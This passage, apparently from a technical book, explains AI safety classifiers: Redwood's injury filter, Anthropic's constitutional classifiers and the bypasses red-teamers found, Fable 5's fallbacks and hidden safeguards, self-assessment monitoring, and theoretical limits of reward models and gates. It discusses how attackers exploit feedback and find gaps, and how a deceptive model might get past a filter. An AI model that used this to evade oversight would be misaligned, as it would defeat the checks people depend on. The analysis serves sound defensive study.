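Filtering also puts much less pressure on the classifier than training would, because the system takes the first sentence that passes instead of searching for the one with the best score. If a share a of a prompt's continuations pass, filtering moves the generator's output distribution by −ln a nats, or about 0.7 nats when half pass. Reinforcement learning could move the generator much further, and towards the classifier's mistakes, as in the earlier experiments with reward models. Redwood Research expected progress on this second step to be easier to measure, since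 a classifier can check outputs far more cheaply than people can, but the classifier would miss its own mistakes.

A filter is safer only as long as the generator isn't trying to get past it. Ziegler's team considered that it might try when deciding which failures to collect. They could have limited contractors to sentences the generator was likely to write, which would have matched its ordinary use. They decided against this partly because the rule would have burdened contractors. They also pointed out that a deceptive generator could choose to write unlikely sentences, so they saw the time needed to find a failure as a measure of how hard it would be for such a generator to get something past the filter.

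In its reassessment, Redwood Research suggested that a future version of the experiment should train the generator after all, and count only vividly described injuries as failures. A weak generator would then almost never fail by accident, because failing would require the ability to describe an injury vividly. The experiment would test whether a capable model can learn to avoid something it is able to do. For a developer who only wants safe stories, the project's results favour keeping the filter and leaving its score out of the generator's reward.

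### After the project

To test attacks and training methods much faster, the team moved on to simpler tasks in which a program could check every output. One question was whether training on weak attacks also protects against strong ones. Redwood staff also worked on the theory of relaxed adversarial training, in which an attacker can describe a situation where a model would fail without having to construct the exact input. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that this work "didn't go anywhere". Redwood later turned to AI control, the search for safeguards that still work if a model deliberately tries to get around them.

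Ziegler told Filan that the classifier had become more robust to the kinds of attack in its training data, but had probably made little progress against some other kinds. The timing experiment could not settle this, because contractors attacked the final classifier in much the same ways as they had when producing its training data. The researcher who found the violent death used the same tool as the contractors but, according to Ziegler and colleagues, different tactics, which were enough to find a far worse failure.

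## Claude Fable 5: a model released behind classifiers

In June 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, publicly released a model that it was unwilling to offer the public without output gates. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, has stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and at launch only a small group of trusted organizations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

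OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in tests. Anthropic's decision on Fable 5 depended on the safeguards, since it considered the model acceptable for general use only with them. One safeguard is training the model to decline dangerous requests, and others look for patterns of misuse afterwards. The classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during the conversation. When one detects something potentially harmful, a less capable model answers instead of Fable 5, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

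### From written rules to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method behind Anthropic's classifiers. It starts with rules instead of labelled examples:

1. The developers write a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
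2. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover all of these categories, with harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Language models and other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, and generate new attacks based on known ones.
4. The developers train one classifier to judge requests and another to judge answers, adding ordinary harmless text to the training data. The second classifier updates its score with every token, so the system can stop an answer partway through.
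5. They choose the thresholds that catch the most attacks while keeping false rejects below fixed limits.

If a new threat appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new training data without asking people to label thousands of examples. The classifier can still have gaps where the rules are vague or where the language model did not generate a relevant example.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated, for an estimated 4,720 hours. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. None of the 113 reports they received showed answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product.

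Many of the best attacks exploited the grading more than the classifiers. A language model scored the answers against a rubric of expected technical details, so very long answers could collect points with tangential material. The attackers therefore probably got less useful information than their scores suggest. The graders in the medical and science experiments also rewarded padding.

An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000. It needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone. The protected model blocked more than 95% of a set of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers. The thousands of hours of human attacks were therefore made on a different system from the one with the low refusal rate. The improved method refused about 1.74% of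 traffic when it covered the prototype's broader subject matter.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several later designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The most important change was to judge each answer together with the conversation that led to it, since some harmful answers look innocent on their own. The final design also has two stages. A probe checks every conversation, using the model's activations as input, as Cundy and Gleave's lie detector does. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

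The table compares four designs. A "serious gap" means a technique that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Serious gaps found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, oldest design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
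| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in compute is large and easy to measure, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. If the final design had been as easy to break as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 3.7 serious gaps on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The attackers' questions and rewards also changed between tests.

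In the third design, attackers in the paid programme found no technique that got detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A paid search shows how hard a classifier is to break for the people who took part. Someone with more skill or better tools may need much less time.

### Nineteen days offline

Both papers are about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The dispute that took Fable 5 offline was about cybersecurity. Anthropic gives these dates:

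- **Tuesday 9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- **Friday 12 June:** The US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the country. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.
- **Friday 26 June:** The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations.
- **Tuesday 30 June:** The government lifted the controls.
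- **Wednesday 1 July:** Fable 5 returned with a new classifier.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic argued that this exposed none of the abilities that set the underlying model apart. In its tests, less capable models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence about the harm from these particular outputs, but weaker evidence about whether the same technique could have unlocked something worse. Testing that would require trying the technique on harder tasks.

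Anthropic trained the new classifier specifically to block the behaviour described in the report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The announcement doesn't say how many attempts this figure is based on.

A 99% block rate would also be less reassuring against someone who can keep trying. If each rewording had an independent 1% chance of passing, a person who tried 100 rewordings would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a long series of blocked requests might attract attention. The 99% figure also applies to only one known technique. Redwood's injury classifier likewise blocked most of the attacks in its training data, but it missed a description of a violent death that someone found with different tactics.

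According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats this judgment and attributes it to Anthropic. Neither account includes CAISI's results. The government's decision to lift the controls suggests that officials were satisfied, but outsiders can't infer from it how often the classifiers fail.

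Anthropic acknowledged when it announced the change that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company promised to reduce these false rejects but did not report how often they occurred before or after the update.

### Blocking some harmless requests on purpose

Much cybersecurity work is dual use, meaning it helps both attackers and defenders. In a second post, published after the model's return, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

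| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, writing exploits | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
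| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow it, with some false rejects |

Whether a high-risk dual-use request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is asking and whether they have permission. The text of a request often doesn't establish either, so a larger classifier with more training data would still make mistakes on these requests.

The safety margin is the part of the lower two categories that the classifiers block. Anthropic sets the classifiers to reject some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to pass. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

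A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the margin helps. Suppose a perfect judge would rate requests from 0 to 10, and only those above 7 can do real harm. Someone finds a phrasing that lowers the classifier's score for any request by two points. If the threshold is 7, harmful requests rated up to 9 now pass. If the threshold is 5, only requests rated up to 7 pass, and the developer was blocking those above 5 as a precaution. A phrasing that lowers scores by four points would let harmful requests through at either threshold. The lower threshold also blocks every ordinary request rated between 5 and 7.

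Ziegler had wanted a margin like this in the injury project. Anthropic said that the Amazon bypass and the other bypasses reported by the end of June fell inside Fable 5's margin or in the ambiguous area beside it, and that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model.

### Scoring a bypass by what it unlocks

When the government acted on the Amazon report, the industry had no agreed way to say how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed a scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic calls it Cyber Jailbreak Severity, with levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

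- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the bypass into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn of it.

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for instance if the bypass reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the bypass is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

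Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability from 2021. If a bypass had led a model to find it in December 2021, and no other tool could have found it then, the bypass would have been serious. The same bypass today would rank as CJS-0 because every scanner now detects the flaw. The Amazon bypass would presumably also rank as CJS-0 if, as Anthropic found, weaker public models could do everything Fable 5 did.

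The scale gives governments and developers a common way to rate bypasses, but the rating depends on who measures the capability gain. Anthropic tested its own model in the Amazon case, so an independent score would be more credible. The scale also rates one bypass at a time, so it can't show how many others remain undiscovered.

### One correct flag in a thousand

Even a very accurate gate produces mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one request in 100,000 is harmful. A classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Ten million requests would give the following results:

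| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | 99,999 |
| Passed | 1 | 9,899,901 |

Of the 100,098 flagged requests, 99 are harmful, or about one in a thousand. Catching the last harmful request would barely change this share, but lowering the false positive rate to 0.05% would raise it to about one in 52.

A second stage is useful because it lets the probe escalate readily without most of its mistakes reaching users. In Cunningham and colleagues' final design, the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, but the whole system refused only 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received.

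In the example, the gate rejects about 1,010 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. It is still worth having if one harmful answer does more than 1,010 times as much damage as one false reject. With a fallback, each false reject does less damage because the user still gets an answer. But a developer who suspended every flagged account would almost always suspend someone whose request was harmless.

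### What the false rejects cost

Before the launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger a fallback, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. Users soon complained that fallbacks were far too frequent. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that standard cancer terminology triggered the safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, though the model answered it normally soon afterwards.

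These complaints don't contradict the 5% figure, because the rate in one subject can be much higher than the average over all sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Counting refusals as failures lowered its score to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. This drop implies that the safeguards were triggered on more than a third of the questions.

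On Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards rerouted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is an average across all tasks, about 15% of them went to Opus 4.8. An outside evaluator who tests Fable 5 in the usual way therefore measures a system made up of two models and the classifiers that route tasks between them. Customers get that system, but its score understates what Fable 5 could do for someone who got past the classifiers.

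Anthropic replies that it expected the frustration and accepted it. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months, including for people with no interest in biology. This defends a broad gate as a temporary measure, but it is less reassuring to biologists, who gained little from the release.

### Safeguards that users couldn't see

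The strongest objections at launch concerned a hidden safeguard. Anthropic said in Fable 5's system card, which describes the model's capabilities and safety tests, that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development". Users would receive worse answers without knowing it. According to IlSoftware.it, the affected subjects included building distributed training systems and designing AI chips. In cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, users could see when a fallback happened.

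Understanding AI quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert calling the policy "appalling" and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calling it "shockingly hostile". Lambert argued that a model is misaligned if it becomes less intelligent without notifying him. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he also saw the launch safeguards as a sign that Anthropic wanted to protect or entrench its lead. Other critics worried for academics who test models or do AI research in the public interest.

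Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic changed the policy so that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The software developer Willison cites a WIRED report on his blog in which the company admitted that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. He welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction.

Hiding a safeguard can improve security because a visible block shows the user which side of the boundary a request fell on, so the user can reword the request and try again. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell broke a digit classifier using only its labels, and Redwood's contractors found failures by watching how a score changed with their edits. Without such feedback, an attacker has to work out from the answer whether the safeguard has acted.

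The protection is limited, though, because a determined attacker can test the model with questions whose answers they already know. Ordinary users rarely do this, so they are more likely to rely on a degraded answer. Users also can't report a false reject they don't notice, so the developer loses an easy source of examples for retraining the classifier. The case for hiding the safeguards was especially weak here because Anthropic already showed users notices in cybersecurity and biology, where it feared much greater harm.

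### Fewer fallbacks in biology

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. The company judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that harmful requests in this field are easy to disguise as ordinary research. Growing a dangerous virus, for example, can be a step towards a vaccine.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a more precise biology classifier. To build it, the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users can ask about lab results, symptoms and coursework with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, now to the newer Opus 5, so professional researchers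 can't yet rely on Fable 5 for much of their work.

The announcement gives no false-accept rate for the old or new classifier, saying only that the new one would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether the 85% reduction in fallbacks came from a more accurate classifier or a more permissive one. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and the new one flags 150 of the same requests. Fallbacks fall by 85% whether those 150 include all ten harmful requests or only five. The detailed new rules make a real improvement plausible, but a developer could also get the same reduction by changing the threshold.

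When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

Anthropic's September report on misuse offers some indirect and mildly encouraging evidence. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* says that the report covers activity disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and that only one of its cases involved Fable or Mythos models, an attempt to copy a model's capabilities. But Fable 5 was available for only about nine weeks of that period, and the report describes selected cases and can't include misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

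Some users may eventually get better access by verifying who they are. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals versions of several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Verification provides information about the user that a classifier can't get from the text of a request, but attackers could try to obtain or steal a verified account.

### A model that reviews its own conversations

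In October, Anthropic described a further layer that relies on Claude's own judgment (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction asking it to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm was involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether it refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more tokens.

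On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is itself a language model following instructions, so these figures measure agreement with another learned classifier. As with Gao and colleagues' gold model, they can't reveal mistakes that both make.

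A false positive rate of 1% would be a serious problem if people had to review every flag, as the base-rate example shows. The priority score lets reviewers start with the most serious cases. Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers.

One objection to self-assessment is that the model may be judging a conversation in which it has just been fooled. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a separate classifier may understand less but is isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. He expects companies to keep both self-assessment and fixed controls that the model can't bypass.

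Anthropic responds in part that self-assessment doesn't replace the other safeguards. Business Today reports that self-assessment flags conversations for investigation but doesn't block anything, and that the existing classifiers still work in real time. Anthropic also acknowledges that self-assessment can miss harmful activity, especially when users try to evade it. Zhang and colleagues add that the assessments should improve as the models do, though a more capable model may also be more useful to an attacker who fools it.

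The 78% average can't settle O'Shei's objection, because harmful requests that Claude refused are probably much easier for it to recognize afterwards. Suppose Claude refused in 60 of 100 harmful conversations and was fooled in the other 40. If self-assessment flagged all 60 refusals but only 18 of the 40 successful attacks, it would still catch 78% overall while missing more than half of the successful attacks. The catch rate among successful attacks would be a better test.

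Users don't see the assessments, so an attacker can't adjust a request until the flag disappears. Self-assessment keeps this main advantage of the hidden safeguard that Anthropic gave up in June, without changing the answer the user receives. But it can't prevent the first harmful answer, since it runs only after Claude has replied.

### Patterns across many requests

A classifier that checks one conversation at a time can miss an attack whose parts look harmless separately. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which the attackers divided the work among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. On 23 November, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which looks for signs of misuse across many requests from a business customer.

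When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report that lists the type of harm and the transcripts involved. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and tells Anthropic what it found. The prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic receives only information about the monitoring. More than 100 customers helped develop the system, and Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated it in private tests.

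The arrangement lets companies with strict privacy rules accept monitoring that they might otherwise refuse. It also means that flags are reviewed by people who know which of their employees are authorized to test the company's defences, information the cyber classifiers usually lack. But Anthropic can't inspect the conversations or train models on them. A customer can report that a flag was wrong, but the transcript that caused it can't be used to train the next classifier.

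## Two proofs about the limits of classifiers

When someone finds a way past a classifier, the developer can retrain it, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. It would be better to know in advance that the classifier is reliable enough, and two mathematical results bear on whether that is possible. The first, about reward models, shows that a low average error on the training data doesn't guarantee a good policy unless the error is unrealistically low. The second is about a system that keeps modifying itself while a classifier decides which changes to accept. It shows that, under certain assumptions, the classifier must either let the total risk grow without limit or almost stop accepting useful changes. The first result's assumptions are much easier to satisfy than the second's.

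### A small average error and a bad policy

A policy's regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best possible policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They assume that a developer trains a reward model until its average error on the training distribution is at most a fraction ε of the range of true rewards, and then finds the policy that scores highest under this model. They call a training distribution safe if every reward model that meets the error target leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L.

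They prove two things:

- If every possible action has some chance of appearing in the training data, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe.
- For any fixed ε, some realistic distributions are unsafe, so a reward model can meet the error target and still produce a policy with high regret.

For example, suppose a user makes a dangerous request and a chatbot can answer in three ways.

| Answer | Share of the training data | True reward | Learned reward |
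|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Curt refusal | 9.9% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Harmful answer in an unusual style | 0.1% | 0.0 | 1.1 |

The reward model is wrong only about the harmful answer, so its average error is 0.001 × 1.1 = 0.0011. But the policy with the highest learned reward always gives the harmful answer, and its regret is 1.

A smaller error target would rule this out. If a policy has a regret of at least L, it sometimes gives an answer whose true reward is at least L below the best one. The policy gives that answer only if the reward model scores it at least as high as the best one, so the errors on the two answers must add up to at least L. The average error is lowest if all of this error falls on the rarest answer, and even then it is at least L times that answer's share of the data. Any reward model with a smaller average error therefore leads to a regret below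 L. With L = 0.5, an average error below 0.0005 is enough in the example. (The exact limit is 0.001, because the harmful answer is a full point worse than the best one.)

Lukas Fluri, the paper's first author, gives the general condition for tasks with many steps in a summary on the forum LessWrong:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × (smallest share of any action) × L

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The range of R is the difference between the highest and lowest reward for one action, and the range of J is the difference in total reward between the best and worst policies. Throughout, "action" means an action in a particular situation. The condition can't be loosened by more than a factor of √2 in general.

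This guarantee is useless for language models because the smallest share is too small. If an answer has 20 tokens and each has a probability of one in ten, the whole answer has a probability of 10^−20. The average error would have to be even smaller, and no test set could confirm an error that small.

### Why more careful sampling doesn't solve it

The proof of the negative result generalizes the example. Suppose the actions of some bad policy together make up less than a fraction ε of the training data, and a reward model gives these actions the highest true reward available but is right about everything else. The model is wrong on less than a fraction ε of the data, and by at most the full range of rewards, so it meets the error target. The bad policy is nevertheless optimal under this model.

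Collecting more examples of bad behaviour may not prevent this if there are many separate ways to behave badly. Suppose the error target is 1% and there are 100 harmful styles of answer with nothing in common. Their shares of the training data can't add up to more than 100%, so however the developer chooses the data, at least one style has a share of 1% or less. The reward model can be completely wrong about that style and still meet the target. Fluri and colleagues prove that, for an error target of ε, every training distribution is unsafe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies that share no actions.

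Fluri's summary gives the example of a harmful answer in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Labellers could add this style to the data once they knew about it, but the same trick works with other symbols, languages and codes. A real reward model would probably recognize many of these as variations of the same harmful answer, but the proof covers every reward model that meets the error target, including any that wouldn't.

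### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty of strength β makes the reward model's mistakes harder to exploit, because the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the learned reward. If the starting policy gives the three answers as often as they appear in the table and β is 0.1, the harmful answer's learned reward of 1.1 raises its probability only from 0.1% to about 0.3%.

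The reward model would have to overrate the harmful answer by more to do serious damage. The next table shows the learned reward at which half of the trained policy's answers are harmful, and the average error this requires if the reward model is right about both refusals.

| Penalty β | Learned reward, harmful answer 1 in 1,000 | Average error | Learned reward, harmful answer 1 in a million | Average error |
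|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Just over 1 (all answers harmful) | 0.001 | Just over 1 (all answers harmful) | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.0017 | 2.4 | 0.0000024 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 0.0079 | 14.8 | 0.000015 |

The penalty raises the error required of the reward model on the harmful answer, but that answer's rarity lowers the average error much faster. If the harmful answer becomes a thousand times rarer, the required learned reward less than doubles, while each point of error on that answer counts a thousand times less in the average. A strong penalty also leaves little room for improvement. With β = 1, a perfect reward model would raise the share of clear refusals only from 90% to about 92%.

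Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for the standard way of training chatbots, which uses a Bradley–Terry reward model and a KL penalty. If every prompt has at least one bad answer that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, then answers sampled from that policy are an unsafe training distribution, whichever prompts the developer chooses. Language models give almost all possible answers a tiny probability, so the condition is easy to meet.

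They also prove a positive result for penalized training. If the starting policy isn't already optimal under the penalized true reward, a small enough error ensures that training lowers the policy's regret, but the result doesn't establish by how much.

The developer could guard against the large learned rewards in the table by capping learned rewards at 1. The harmful answer could then at most tie with the clear refusal, and the penalty would keep it rare. The cap stops a reward model from greatly overrating rare answers, but the model could still underrate good answers or overrate a bad answer that is already common.

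*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related theorem about rewards that a program infers from demonstrations. The loss from using estimated values is at most a constant times the average error in those values. This guarantee weakens as the data become less representative, because the constant grows with the square root of the mismatch between the data and the best policy. If a situation is 100 times as common under the best policy as in the data, the constant is ten times as large as with a perfect match. The constant also grows as the penalty weakens, and it grows a thousandfold if the best policy gives some action a probability of only one in a million.

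### How much the worst case matters

The theorem does not show how often training produces a bad reward model. Fluri and colleagues treat the training procedure as a black box, so they count a distribution as unsafe if even one bad reward model meets the error target, whether or not any real procedure would find it. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and calls the results "weak evidence" that current alignment methods are not ready for high-stakes use. He also suggests that the results might help explain why jailbreaks are so hard to eliminate. That is possible, but confirming it would require evidence about real reward models.

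The proof also assumes that the developer finds the best policy under the reward model. Real training stops earlier, and in measurements of overoptimization the true score often rises before it falls. A developer can't use the theorem to predict where that rise ends.

For training without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues derive an exact test of whether a distribution is safe, expressed as a set of linear inequalities. In the three-answer example with L = 0.5, the inequality that determines safety requires the harmful answer's share of the data to exceed ε. But computing the inequalities requires the true reward for every action, so a developer who could run the test wouldn't need a reward model.

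The result helps explain why on-policy labelling works. On-policy labelling changes the distribution on which the developer measures the error. Once the harmful answer makes up half of the labelled outputs, the mistake in the first table adds 0.55 to the average error instead of 0.0011, so it has a large effect on training.

### A gate that never stops judging

A release gate usually evaluates a finished model. If a system keeps changing its own parameters, a gate might have to evaluate thousands of changes, and the small risk of error on each one accumulates. With a constant false-accept rate of 0.1% and an unsafe proposal at every step, the chance of accepting no unsafe changes is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 10,000.

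Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks what would be needed for this to continue forever. Let f_n be the chance that the gate accepts the proposal at step n if it is unsafe, and s_n the chance that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

1. The sum of all f_n is finite. If each f_n is below one and the mistakes are independent, the system then has some chance of never accepting an unsafe change.
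2. The sum of all s_n is infinite, so the gate doesn't stop accepting safe changes after a while.

A gate can easily meet the first condition alone by rejecting everything, or the second alone by accepting everything. To meet both, it has to become stricter over time without rejecting too many safe changes. Scrivens argues that no classifier can do this if f_n falls as a power of n, such as 1/n².

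### Deriving the bound

The argument uses only one inequality, which Scrivens acknowledges is standard. The gate receives some features x of each proposed change. Let the likelihood ratio ℓ(x) be the frequency of x among safe changes divided by its frequency among unsafe ones.

1. The accept rate for safe changes, s, equals the average of ℓ(x) over unsafe changes, counting only those that the gate accepts. Multiplying by ℓ(x) converts the frequencies among unsafe changes into those among safe ones.
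2. Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product. For any number α above 1, it gives s ≤ (average of ℓ^α over all unsafe changes)^(1/α) × f^((α − 1)/α).
3. The first factor doesn't depend on the gate at all. Call it C, and write b for (α − 1)/α, which is always below 1.

This gives

s ≤ C × f^b.

The constant C equals e^(b·D), where D is the Rényi divergence of order α between safe and unsafe changes. Rényi divergence is related to KL divergence, and higher orders give more weight to features that are much more common among safe changes. If D is large, the gate can easily distinguish the two groups and the bound is loose.

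If f_n = 1/n^p, then s_n is at most C/n^(pb), and the sum of these terms is finite when pb is greater than 1. A large enough α ensures this for any p above 1, provided D is finite at that order. Scrivens gives a second proof that doesn't use Hölder's inequality.

Suppose the gate sees a single number that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both groups, and the averages for safe and unsafe changes are one standard deviation apart. For these curves, D is half of α. With α = 3, D is 1.5 and b is 2/3, so C = e^(2/3 × 1.5) = e, or about 2.72. If f_n = 1/n², then

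s_n ≤ 2.72 / n^(4/3).

By step 100, the gate accepts at most 0.6% of safe changes. The sum of 1/n^(4/3) over all steps is about 3.60, so

expected number of safe changes ever accepted ≤ 2.72 × 3.60 ≈ 9.8.

The total is an upper limit because some proposals will be unsafe. It is also somewhat too high because the bound exceeds 1 at the first two steps, which no probability can. Limiting those steps to 1 reduces the total to 8.0, and calculating the best possible classifier exactly gives about 5. (The schedule accepts everything at the first step. A cautious developer would start with a lower risk, which reduces the total further.)

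Scrivens wrongly argues from these bell curves that no valid bound can have an exponent above 2/3. Taking α = 10 in the same derivation gives b = 0.9 and C = 90, which is also a valid bound and falls faster as f approaches zero. The original bound doesn't depend on the mistaken argument.

### A slower schedule and better information

The impossibility depends on how quickly the risk falls. If f_n falls like 1/(n × (ln n)²) instead of 1/n², the total risk is still finite, but the best classifier in the bell-curve example accepts an unlimited number of safe changes. Scrivens acknowledges this exception but says it makes little difference in practice, because the number of accepted changes grows very slowly. If each of N steps has the same risk and the total risk is at most B, the best classifier accepts at most N times its accept rate for safe changes at f = B/N.

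The table shows this limit for B = 1. The middle column is Scrivens's example, in which the averages are one standard deviation apart. In the last column they are 3.8 standard deviations apart, roughly the separation implied by the error rates of Redwood's injury filter at its strict threshold.

| Steps | Safe changes accepted at most, separation 1 | Safe changes accepted at most, separation 3.8 |
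|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 760 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 5,300 |
| 100,000 | 55 | 32,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 170,000 |

A classifier that separates the groups well can therefore be useful for a very long time, even though its accept rate eventually approaches zero. The last column is only an illustration, because it assumes the bell curves hold far beyond the range that two missed injuries can support. Changes to a model may also be much harder to judge than sentences about injuries.

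The bound also assumes that the gate's information has a fixed limit. A developer could instead run more tests as the stakes rise. If each test separates the groups by one standard deviation and the tests make independent errors, k tests together separate them by √k standard deviations. At step 1,000,000, the 1/n² schedule allows a false-accept rate of one in a trillion. About 50 such tests would reach that rate while accepting half of the safe changes. The number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of n.

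Independent tests are hard to build because tests often share blind spots, as OpenAI's user ratings and A/B test did for GPT-4o. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't remove a shared mistake. False-accept rates this low are also hard to measure. By step 1,000, the schedule allows only one false accept in a million, and confirming that rate would require testing about three million unsafe changes.

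### Changes that are recognizably safe

Scrivens's proof requires that every set of features that sometimes occurs among safe changes also sometimes occur among unsafe ones. Scrivens argues that overlap between the two groups is unavoidable, since perfect separation would make the gate's task trivial. But many cases lie between complete separation and the overlap the proof requires.

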